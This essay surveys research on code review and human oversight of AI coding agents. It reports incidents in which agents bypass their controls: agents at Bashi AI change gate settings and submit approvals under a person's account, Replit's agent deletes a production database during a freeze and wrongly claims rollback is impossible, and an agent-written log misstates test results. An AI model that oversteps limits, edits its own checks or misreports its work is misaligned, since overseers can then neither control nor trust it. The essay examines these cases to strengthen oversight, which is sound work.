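*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts, company articles and Reddit discussions to look for explanations that interviews with a few dozen people can miss. Language models labelled passages in a sample of 3,100 texts, and the quotations behind the labels came from 2,669 of them. The researchers then worked out by hand how the ideas were connected. Their theory has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 proposed links between them.

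Many of the links in the theory involve depth of review, or how much attention a reviewer gives a change. A heavier load makes people skim, and it also lowers their motivation, which reduces depth further. Reviewers give polished code less attention because it looks trustworthy, but they review more deeply when they are suspicious of AI code. The theory also includes a vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave people with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes their next review less effective.

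Sources differ on whether stricter review rules slow changes down or speed them up, a question central to the argument over who should review. Agarwal and colleagues propose that both can be right, because requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring approval only for important changes lets the rest through sooner.

The paper describes its theory as proposed, not validated. The texts overrepresent enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell, and some of the texts may be AI-written. The number of posts that repeat a claim is not a reliable measure of how likely it is to be true.

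In the researchers' own GitHub sample, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. This also complicates the popular story that people are giving up on review. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less otherwise.

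### The social cost of objecting

A reviewer who rejects an agent's change also holds up a colleague, who may have a target to meet. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a requirement to merge three pull requests a week, and others thought such numbers counted for more than other work in performance reviews. Another interviewee complained that managers assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and leave no time for review. Some of the pressure comes from the developers who submit the changes, and one reviewer said of them, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

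Other studies describe pressure to adopt AI. A developer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that every meeting was now about AI. One of the 14 participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said that executives who push AI without understanding its security problems add to the risk in production code. Developers' online posts in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) include complaints about employers who impose the tools. At such companies, an objection to one migration can look like an objection to company policy, though none of these studies tested whether people withhold criticism for that reason.

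Objecting can also seem pointless. One interviewee blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later, because the AI had no memory of the first. Another spent his time coaching an agent through the pull request's author, who passed his comments along. A correction that the agent forgets prevents a mistake only once, instead of the many times it could if a colleague learned from it. In the survey, 62% of 322 respondents said that review felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed.

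Respondents saw repeated mistakes less often than before, so the survey doesn't support the wider claim that corrections have stopped working. Teams may be getting better at storing corrections where agents will find them. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees, who is also a co-author of their paper, wants every important rule turned into an automatic check. The shop could block any migration that sets a currency without looking up the customer's country, so nobody would have to repeat that objection.

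AI can also make criticism less awkward. A reviewer who uses AI can tell the author that the complaint comes from the AI and "it's not me", as one interviewee said, and the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way. Of the same 322 respondents, 31% said authors take comments less personally than before and 12% disagreed, so most saw no clear difference. Taking comments less personally could be a real benefit, because in a survey cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of people whose open-source contributions had been turned down said the experience had discouraged them.

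The drawback is that authors can more easily ignore an objection that no person has endorsed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents said that authors left AI comments unanswered at least half the time. Some reviewers add a note that they have read the code themselves. Authors can also blame the AI for their code, and one text in Agarwal and colleagues' sample recommends banning the excuse "the AI did it" so that authors know the code is theirs. A reviewer who adopts an AI's criticism could reasonably accept the same rule and defend the criticism as their own.

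Disagreement about AI can also damage a team. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) describes a team that had written its own guidelines for using AI. After a production problem that the team linked to AI-generated code, a developer who distrusted AI began to examine an enthusiastic colleague's work more closely. Others became reluctant to review code they suspected was AI-written. Discussions grew polarised, and psychological safety (people's confidence that they can speak up without suffering for it) declined. The account comes from one interviewee and doesn't show whether the sceptic's closer reviews found real faults.

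None of these studies directly measures fear of rejecting AI work. Pressure to review faster is related, but a reviewer can feel it without being afraid of anyone. Researchers could ask reviewers anonymously whether they had recently approved a change they wanted to reject, and why. A company could also submit changes containing similar deliberate faults, some under a manager's name and others under a junior developer's, with both people's consent, and compare how often reviewers reject them.

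## Case reports of skipped gates

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI, a London startup, merged into its product between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The product analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Manji, the company's technical lead, studied his own team, so he had both interviews with reviewers and the records of the same reviews. Researchers who interview reviewers seldom see those records.

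Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence, although SOC 2 doesn't require a second reviewer.

Three people worked on the code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. The other two, both engineers, reviewed pull requests and wrote code with their own agents. One of Manji's sessions merged finished work, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals in his name. No agent had its own GitHub account.

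### Merges with a valid approval

Manji compared GitHub's records of reviews, commits and tests with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions, which went back to 14 September. For each merge, he checked whether an account other than the author's had approved the exact version merged before the merge, and whether that version had passed the required test by then. The table leaves out 63 routine updates by a bot.

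| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Valid approval and passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 (27%) | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 (98%) | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 (100%) | 263 (100%) |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. In the transition period, the team required an approval before each merge but suspended this rule for individual merges, mostly as a recorded emergency measure during a security repair. Of the 17 merges that broke the rule, 13 received an approval afterwards and four never did.

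Branch protection stayed on from 3 October, and every merge into the main branch complied with it. This confirms that enforcement worked, but it doesn't show whether the reviews were careful.

The six exceptions in the enforced period were merges between working branches, which the gate did not cover. On 14 October an agent merged seven related changes into one another in 58 seconds, six of them before the test had started on the new versions. The combined change then needed a new approval and a passing test to enter the main branch, and it got both. The record does not show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the separate changes.

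Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the setup period, up from 2.7%, but they made only 30 such requests in all, so chance could explain the difference. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour to 21.7 hours. However, merges per week nearly tripled and the tests changed too, and Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the gate.

Some of the extra reviewing covered nothing new. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the approved version, but in 29 of these cases the commit only brought the branch up to date. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". A team's approval count will include these repeat approvals as well as the careful ones.

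### An account name and a decision

Of the 263 merges into the main branch, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. All 71 were pull requests from the engineers' accounts, which produced 78 of the merges. The rule was supposed to make a second person check an engineer's work before it reached the product, but for 91% of the merges from engineers' accounts, the only evidence of that check was an approval sent by an agent.

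Manji had made some of these 71 approval decisions himself and left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who made each one. By mid-October, 43 of the approvals had reached production, and Manji expects the auditor to read them as approvals by the technical lead.

The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but that doesn't prove unaided human review either. One engineer said that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to compare with this account.

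The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded this written dissent as two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A request for changes would have blocked the merges.

Agents also sometimes changed the gate's settings, which they could do because they shared an account with administrator rights. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch during the transition period matches such a change in the transcripts. An auditor who only counted approvals for that period would find one on 55 of the 59 merges. Comparing times would show that 14 of those approvals came after the merge, but the auditor would need a history of the settings to learn how those merges had been possible.

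Bashi AI had almost no record of changes to its gate. Manji could read the current settings on GitHub, but the company's plan did not give him the audit log he needed to see earlier ones. He pieced the history together from the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, and from a change log that agents had helped to write. That log recorded four merges as having passed the required test when the test had failed or had not yet run. An audit therefore needs a list of changes to the gate as well as a list of approvals, and the agents working under the gate should not be able to edit either list.

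Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the protection settings. He had not tested any of these changes, and agents were still using his account three days after the study period ended.

He also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed both of the engineers he surveyed. His counts deserve more trust than his explanations because they come from GitHub's records, but outsiders can't check them because the repository is private. Whether or not the startup is typical, any team whose agents use people's logins will produce the same ambiguous record.

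### The grading tool and its own gate

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading tool that a developer at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland built with a coding assistant, without writing any of the code by hand. A language model proposes a score for each answer, and the tool records the score only after the teacher accepts or changes it. The developer, who was also the teacher, used it to grade a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers.

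Her own process was less strict than the tool. Each code change was supposed to start from a prompt specification, a short document that states what to build, why, how it fits the existing design and what the tests must verify. On the fifth day she added a rule that changes should go through a pull request, but nothing enforced it. That day the assistant edited and committed code across many steps in a single turn. Only 5 of the day's 39 code commits had a prompt specification, and eight revisions of the user interface had no test. The lapse was obvious from the commit record afterwards, but nobody noticed it at the time.

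On the sixth day a guard stopped the assistant from writing to the main branch. Of the 27 code changes that followed, 22 had a specification and 26 had a test. The guard forced the assistant to use pull requests but apparently did not check for a specification, which would explain why five changes lacked one.

The rise from 13% to 81% probably overstates the improvement. The baseline is the worst day, and Weber and colleagues count commits before the guard but "code changes" after it. If one change can contain several commits, the two percentages measure slightly different things. Weber and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal and mention setbacks that they don't count.

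The paper uses the lapse to explain what it calls the oversight inversion. With autocomplete, the developer had to accept every change before it entered the code, so oversight took no effort and nobody could skip it. A coding agent can finish and commit a whole series of changes before the developer reaches the intended checkpoint, and no single step looks like a violation, so somebody now has to enforce oversight.

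This makes autocomplete sound safer than it was, since a developer could always accept a suggestion without reading it. But autocomplete stopped after each suggestion, while an agent keeps going until something stops it. Weber and colleagues limit the claim to assistants that commit across many steps. The claim also fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers, most of whom never followed an agent's reasoning while it worked.

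### Advice that the developer accepted

The lapse happened while the assistant was repairing damage that began with its own bad advice. The developer's tool repeated its scoring rules in each screen, and she had wanted to move them into one shared module. The assistant advised against this as over-engineering, and she gave in. The same afternoon she added a second grading method. The copies of the rules no longer matched, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results with no warning. She had the rules moved into a shared module that night.

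Weber and colleagues distinguish this episode from the lapse because the assistant persuaded the developer rather than bypassing her. A stricter gate would not have helped, since she made the decision that a gate would have required. Cloudflare's AI reviewer, which can argue back, could likewise talk people out of a sound objection.

The advice was defensible while the tool had one grading method, but another was added within hours. Weber and colleagues therefore recommend recording each design decision with its assumptions and a condition for reopening it. If the developer had noted that repeated rules were acceptable only with a single grading method, adding another would have met the condition for reopening the decision. This helps only if somebody checks the old decisions whenever a requirement changes.

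### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the data in his production database anyway.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data himself. LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he says Replit's rollback had worked after all. If he had accepted the agent's answer, he could have lost the data for good. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model produced this statement when Lemkin asked for an explanation, and it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

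In a post of 20 July, which NDTV quotes, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and that users could restore backups with one click. He also promised a refund, an investigation and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without editing the code.

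The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing stopped the agent from violating it. The planning mode is closer to a real gate. Separating the databases offers more protection, of the kind Willison prefers, because it removes the agent's access to customers' data.

### Amazon's two disputes

Amazon tightened its approval process after an incident in December 2025, but denies that AI caused the incident. According to Tech Brew (2026), the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and recreated part of a production environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It says the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the disruption. TechTarget dates this statement to 20 February 2026.

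An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a working environment. The two accounts are compatible, since the role could have allowed an action that the agent then chose.

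Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards, which suggests that this access did not always require a second person. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. Given Bashi AI's experience, a team copying this rule should also specify whether the peer's agent may submit the approval.

The other dispute concerns several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relates the Financial Times's account of an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents until someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a reported plan to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

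Amazon denies much of this, saying that only one of the outages involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause unrelated to AI, on the grounds that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

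Amazon may still have introduced stricter rules afterward. NDTV, citing documents that Business Insider obtained, quotes a senior vice president's plan for temporary "controlled friction" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The quoted passage concerns changes to important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them, while Amazon's denial concerns engineers who use AI tools. Both would be accurate if Amazon slowed down all changes to those systems.

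Opinions of current code review vary within Amazon. One anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues relied on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". A single remark can't establish how common this is at a company that large.

The wiki incident is more like the bad advice in St. Gallen than Replit's deletion. A person took the action, presumably with the authority to do so. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which may correct that piece of advice but won't stop engineers from following other outdated pages.

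### Repairs compared

| Case | What was skipped | Who noticed | Time to the repair | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashi AI | Approval before merging | Technical lead, from records | Eight days from the first attempt to lasting enforcement | On the main branch, for the two weeks studied |
| St. Gallen | Specifications, tests, pull requests | Developer, from the commit record | One day | Mostly, with setbacks |
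| Replit | A freeze and an instruction to show changes first | The customer | Repairs announced two days after his posts | No results in the announcement |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Disputed; second-person review not yet mandatory | Not stated | Not stated | No results in the statement |
| Amazon, March 2026 | A check on the AI tool's advice | Not stated | Not stated | No results in the statement |

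Written instructions failed in three of these cases. Replit's agent ignored a freeze, and the St. Gallen assistant ignored a new working rule. At Bashi AI in August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team discovered this only through a routine query. The company later accumulated 45 standing corrections for its agents. Technical controls fully backed three of them and partly backed seven, while the other 35 existed only as text.

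The two repairs with published results both took an ability away from the agent or the account it used. At Bashi AI, the account could no longer merge unapproved work into the main branch, and in St. Gallen, the assistant could no longer write to that branch directly. But Bashi AI still can't distinguish Manji's approvals from his agents', and the St. Gallen guard doesn't address persuasive advice.

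It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these repairs. Teams usually tighten a gate after an unusually bad period, which tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. If the share of commits with a specification varied between 10% and 90% from day to day with no change in the process, a report that started on a 10% day would almost certainly show progress. The St. Gallen developer had also just spent an evening repairing broken screens, so she may have been more careful the next day even without a guard. At Bashi AI, the tests, the merging routine and the mix of work all changed during the same weeks as the gate.

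Neither team measured whether its product had fewer faults afterwards. More specifications and approvals don't guarantee better software, because a specification can be wrong and an approval can be careless. The two weeks at Bashi AI were also too short to reveal any normalisation of deviance.

These cases also don't show how often gates fail or how often stricter ones succeed. Lemkin's loss became public because he posted about it, and Amazon explained its incidents in response to newspaper reports. Manji and Weber's group wrote about repairs that had worked at least in part. A company whose engineers had only learned to work around a stricter gate would have less reason to publish the numbers.

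## How disagreement logs are kept and used

The shop's reviewer stops one mistake by rejecting the currency migration. Recording the reason could also help the next reviewer, the people who maintain the agent's instructions, and anyone who later investigates a similar fault. Such records are often missing. Public projects close many agent pull requests without giving a reason, and Bashi AI can't identify which of its approvals came from a person.

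### What an entry holds

AWS advises teams to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. That is a reasonable minimum, but a reader of the log also needs to know exactly what the reviewer rejected and whether the rejection turned out to be right.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a more detailed format. CHAP is a set of message formats that people and agents use to assign work, review it and record their decisions. In one example, an engineer dismisses an AI reviewer's warning that an attacker could slip commands into a database query. This table compares the record of that dismissal with an entry for the shop's migration.

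| Part of the entry | The shop's migration | CHAP's dismissal record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact AI output | The migration at one specific commit | A reference to the AI reviewer's stored output |
| Human decision | Rejected | "decide.reject" |
| Person | The reviewer's own account | An address that begins with "human:" |
| Time | 14 May, 10:32 | A timestamp on the message that carries the record |
| Reason category | Wrong data | "false-positive" |
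| Short rationale | Some of these customers are Swiss | The query is safe, and the AI misread the code |
| Later outcome | No currency complaints after 90 days | No field |

The outcome matters because the engineer may have been wrong about the query. Nobody knows the outcome at the time of the dismissal, so the team would have to add it later in a new entry that refers to the old one.

CHAP has a separate record for when a person corrects an AI output instead of rejecting it. The record stores the differences between the two versions and an optional flag, "intent_preserved", which is true if the person improved how the agent expressed a decision and false if the person replaced the decision itself. A team could use the flag to tell whether an agent's decisions are bad or just badly expressed. But people may set the flag inconsistently. In one of the paper's examples, a developer calls an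 AI warning a false positive, lowers its severity and marks the intent as preserved, although another reader could say the developer overruled the warning.

These examples are hypothetical. The dismissal comes from one of the paper's twelve scenarios, about a startup with sixty engineers. Another scenario describes an invented developer whose log contains 31 false positives, 22 of them with the same cause. CHAP is still a draft, and its makers at Brightbeam AI have published working software for it but list empirical evaluation as future work.

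A team can record much of this without a new protocol. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow at a large software organisation in which an agent drafts architecture documents. The revision history records each change between the draft and the approved version, along with the reviewer who asked for it, so readers can tell the agent's draft from people's corrections. However, the study scored only unreviewed drafts, so its results don't show how well this history works in practice.

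### Storage that nobody can quietly edit

In append-only storage, people can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones. To correct a mistake, they add another entry. CHAP handles rollbacks the same way, by recording the reversal and leaving the original decision in place.

CHAP can also link its entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash. If somebody changes entry 40 from "rejected" to "approved", its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and anyone who checks the chain can see that something has changed.

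An administrator who controls the whole log could still change entry 40 and recalculate every later hash. CHAP has two optional defences. Each participant can sign messages with a private key, so the administrator can't forge them. The team can also register entries with an outside service that issues receipts, which would expose a rewritten history. Shahid and colleagues warn that this service needs independent witnesses, because an administrator who also controlled the witnesses could deceive everyone.

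A signature identifies the key but not who used it. If an agent can sign with a person's key, the log will attribute the agent's decisions to that person. As Shahid and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that a reviewer read the code.

Auditors should be able to read the log but not change it or the code. In CHAP's startup scenario, the security team verifies the history of dismissals without write access to the engineers' tools. Engineers and agents should not be able to alter the auditors' copy. A small team could do this by sending each entry to a separate storage account that only the logging software can write to.

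Bashi AI's lack of a settings history is a reason to log changes to the gate as well as review decisions. Suppose an administrator switches off the approval rule at 02:00, an agent merges the migration at 02:01, and the administrator restores the rule at 02:02. By morning the settings look normal, and a log of review decisions contains nothing about the merge. The team needs to log each settings change with the old value, the new value, who made it and why. It also needs to log each bypass with the result of the later check.

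CHAP covers only part of this. It records changes to its own rules and operating modes, but none of its listed methods represents a bypass. Someone who pushes straight to the protected branch never sends a CHAP message, so the team has to compare the code host's list of merges with the log to find the bypass. The log also leaves out messages that CHAP's software refuses, which a team would want to see because ten refused attempts to change a gate in one night deserve attention.

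### Google's "Not useful" button

Companies have documented using records of disagreement to tune automated reviewers, find repeated errors and train models. Google was doing the first two long before AI coding agents, with a system called Tricorder. During code review, it displays warnings from static analysis tools, which check code for problems without running it.

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, described its feedback system in 2015. Developers could click "Not useful" on a warning, reviewers could click "Please fix", and authors could apply a suggested fix. Google calculated a not-useful rate for each tool:

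not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

If a tool's rate reached 10%, Google put the tool on probation, and its writer had to show progress. If the rate rose above 25%, Google could turn the tool off immediately, but it normally worked with the writer to fix the problem. The overall rate in 2014 was typically about 5%.

The clicks helped people find specific faults. In week 24 of that year, a tool that checks documentation comments began to receive many more "Not useful" clicks. Its writer used the click logs and bug reports to trace the increase to a new bug, and released a fix in week 33. Google later described another case, in which developers complained every week that a warning about text formatting was wrong. The warning was correct but badly worded, and the complaints stopped when the team rewrote it.

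On an average day in the 2015 study, people clicked "Please fix" on 716 of about 93,000 findings and "Not useful" on 48. The review screen hid most findings because they concerned unchanged lines, but developers also fixed some problems without clicking anything and ignored others. Sadowski and colleagues therefore call clicks an imperfect measure of quality, though a good signal of "developer annoyance".

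Early versions of Google's code analysis system let each developer hide the results of particular tools. When Google removed this setting, developers complained at once, and their complaints exposed real faults, including a C++ checker that was running on code in another language. Nobody had known the checker needed fixing because developers had been hiding its output. A team that lets people mute an AI reviewer can miss its faults in the same way.

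Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even when the warning is correct. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a tool is worth developers' time, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the code is safe.

### AI reviewers that learn from dismissals

At Google, a person investigated the complaints and changed the tool, but some newer AI reviewers adjust automatically in response to feedback. Bito's *What Shipped This Week* (February 2025) announced that negative feedback on a comment, given with a checkbox on GitHub or a thumbs-down on GitLab, would change later suggestions. Kodus describes a reviewer that compares new suggestions with those a team has liked or rejected, then filters the new ones before anyone sees them.

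Cursor added a similar feature to Bugbot, its AI reviewer, in April 2026. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* lists three signals: downvotes, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about problems that Bugbot missed. Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules and tests them on incoming pull requests. It automatically promotes rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. People can also edit or delete the rules.

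More than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning, and Bugbot had produced more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, at most about 40% of those repositories had a rule, so the feature had not yet changed anything in most of them.

Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, has documented how it uses dismissals of AI review comments to train a model. A language model writes the comments, and a smaller model filters them by predicting which ones will lead the code's author to make a change. Atlassian trained the filter on more than 53,000 comments from its own repositories, labeling a comment good if the author later changed the line it was on and bad if not. With the filter, 40% to 45% of comments led to a change, close to Atlassian's figure of about 45% for comments by people.

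Code changes were a practical signal for Atlassian because every merged pull request shows whether the author changed the commented line, while few engineers volunteer a rating. Atlassian reports that in a test of a later version, engineers chose to rate a comment in only 4% of runs, or 8.8% when the AI had more background information.

Developers also pass on corrections by hand. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 25% reported adding human feedback from reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or background information, and 11% reported scaling back AI review after negative feedback.

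There is less evidence about using logs in incident investigations and compliance. CHAP includes an invented scenario in which a founder replays a log to find out why a customer received the wrong refund policy. Manji investigated real events at Bashi AI but had no complete log, so his study can't show how well one would work.

### Learning to avoid objections

A tool that learns from dismissals can improve its figures by becoming more accurate or by no longer making comments that people dislike. Cursor tunes Bugbot on its resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging. Cursor says an AI judges which bugs they fixed. The rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to about 78% in 2026, and Zhao treats the unresolved reports as false positives. But a developer may leave a real bug alone because the fix would take a day or because they don't understand the report.

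Suppose an AI reviewer makes 50 comments about variable names, and developers act on 45. It also makes 50 comments about how the shop handles data. Of these, 25 identify real faults, but developers fix only 15 because the repairs are difficult. The resolution rate across all 100 comments is 60%. If the tool stops commenting on data, the rate rises to 90%, but it no longer reports the 25 faults. The Swiss orders could easily be among them, since a reviewer who had forgotten Switzerland would dismiss a warning about currencies.

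Bugbot may have avoided this. Zhao reports that it found more bugs as its resolution rate rose, so it was not simply reporting less. But a count of reported bugs can't show whether it had shifted towards faults that are easy to fix. Checking that would require testing it on known faults of different kinds.

Atlassian's filter carries a clearer risk because it reads only the text of a comment, not the code. It can learn which wording tends to lead to changes, but it can't check whether a comment is true. Its training labels are also rough. By Atlassian's own figure, more than half of human reviewers' comments lead to no change on the line, and many of those comments are presumably worthwhile. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined developers' replies to AI comments that had not led to a valid fix, and found that 14% of the replies showed the comment had prompted reflection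 or debate. The paper counts this as a benefit, but a label based on changed lines marks such comments as failures.

Dismissals also provide no information about faults the tool failed to flag. Incomplete comments were the most common problem with AI review in Newman and colleagues' survey, where 54% of respondents encountered them at least half the time. Bugbot's use of human reviewers' comments helps fill this gap, but only while people still review the code and notice what Bugbot missed.

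Recording better reasons would reduce the risk. CodeRabbit's *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning* argues that an AI reviewer learns more from explanations than from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is plausible, even though CodeRabbit sells a reviewer that learns from explanations. A team needs to separate at least "this is wrong" from "this is right, but we won't fix it now", which is roughly the distinction between GitHub's "Incorrect" and "Won't fix". Only the first should be used to train a tool not to raise similar issues, and a second person should confirm it when the issue involves security or data loss.

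Researchers are beginning to study such reasons on real projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines which concerns lead developers to dismiss CodeRabbit's reviews, and *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how a developer's experience affects acceptance. If beginners and experts dismiss different comments, a tool that weights every dismissal equally will learn from the wrong people on some subjects.

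Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming that overrides are correct, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. A team can keep the comments that a learned rule would have suppressed and ask an expert to check a sample each month. If the expert finds that those comments identified real faults, the team should delete the rule, even if developers prefer fewer comments.

### Two teams with the same override rate

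A log also lets a team calculate its override rate, but the rate alone reveals very little about the reviewers. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, h the catch rate, and f the share of good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. The override rate is

p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a careful team uses a good agent, with p = 2%, h = 90% and f = 1.2%. An inattentive team uses a worse agent, with p = 15%, h = 13.6% (the catch rate Anthropic's testers achieved on dangerous commands) and f = 1.1%. Both teams have an override rate of about 3%.

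| For every 10,000 outputs | Careful team, good agent | Inattentive team, worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 200 | 1,500 |
| Bad outputs stopped | 180 | 204 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 118 | 94 |
| Total rejected | 298 | 298 |
| Bad outputs let through | 20 | 1,296 |

The inattentive team lets through 65 times as many bad outputs, but checking whether rejections were justified would make it look like the better team. About 68% of its rejections are correct, compared with 60% for the careful team, because the inattentive team's agent produces more bad outputs for reviewers to find.

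This matters when a company uses the rate to decide how much freedom to give an agent. One of CHAP's sample rules for moving an agent to a mode with less review sets a maximum override rate. Both teams would meet a limit of 5%. The sample rules also require a period with no critical incidents and a person's consent. These requirements help, but an inattentive team may not have noticed its incidents yet.

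### How to measure what reviewers miss

Seeded faults measure the catch rate directly. If a team plants 40, the careful reviewers in the example should catch about 36 and the inattentive ones about five. Because of chance, a team that caught 36 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 76% to 97%, and a team that caught five could have one from about 4% to 27%. Forty faults are therefore enough to tell these two teams apart, but not to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

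The team can then estimate how many bad outputs its agent produces. A second reviewer checks the rejected outputs and finds that 180 of every 10,000 outputs were rightly rejected. Dividing 180 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 200 bad outputs. For the other team, 204 divided by 13.6% gives 1,500. This works only if the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the shop plants spelling mistakes, for example, the catch rate won't show whether reviewers notice problems with Swiss orders.

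Seeded faults need some precautions:

- Tell reviewers that the team plants faults, but not when.
- Block seeded changes from merging automatically, and keep a list that somebody checks afterwards.
- Plant them rarely, because frequent planting makes the measured catch rate too high.
- Exclude them from the override rate and from anything that trains a tool.
- Show reviewers what they missed soon afterwards.

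Reviewing a sample again is a useful check because it uses real changes. In a random sample of 200 approved outputs, the careful team would expect to find no bad ones, or perhaps one, while the inattentive team would expect about 27. Even if the second reviewers caught only half of those, the difference would be obvious. The second reviewers should not know who approved the change, and some of them should have different knowledge from the original reviewer, because people with the same gap in their knowledge will miss the same errors.

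Defects found after approval take less work to collect if the log links each one to the approval that let it through. But many defects are found long afterwards or never, so counting only the known ones overstates the share that reviewers catch. If only 100 of the inattentive team's 1,296 misses were ever found, the team would calculate a catch rate of 204 out of 304, or 67%, almost five times the true figure. Amazon's developers of code-checking rules face a similar problem. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that companies usually can't calculate accuracy on their own code because nobody knows all the right answers, so they count how often a recommendation leads to a code change.

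Two other measures show whether people can use the gate. The first is the time to reject, which runs from when a reviewer opens the request until the system records the rejection. The second is the wait before a reviewer opens it. A team should measure the two separately so it knows whether to add reviewers to shorten the wait or simplify the form to speed up rejection. It should also compare the time to reject with the time to approve, since tired reviewers have a reason to approve if rejecting takes much longer.

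The bypass rate is the share of changes requiring a decision that passed the gate without one. It should include changes that used the emergency path, with a separate count of those that somebody checked afterwards. If 20 of 100 changes bypass the gate and colleagues check 15 of them the next day, the bypass rate is 20% and five changes remain unchecked.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on oversight and logs that apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, and AI for listed purposes in areas that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Repairing an online shop's checkout code is not a listed purpose. If a coding agent helps write an AI system that scores people's creditworthiness, that system is high-risk,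 but this alone does not make the agent high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't generally require logs to include the reasons for a human decision or the name of the person who made it, so a log can satisfy Article 12 without being a disagreement log. However, logs for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must identify the people who verified the results.

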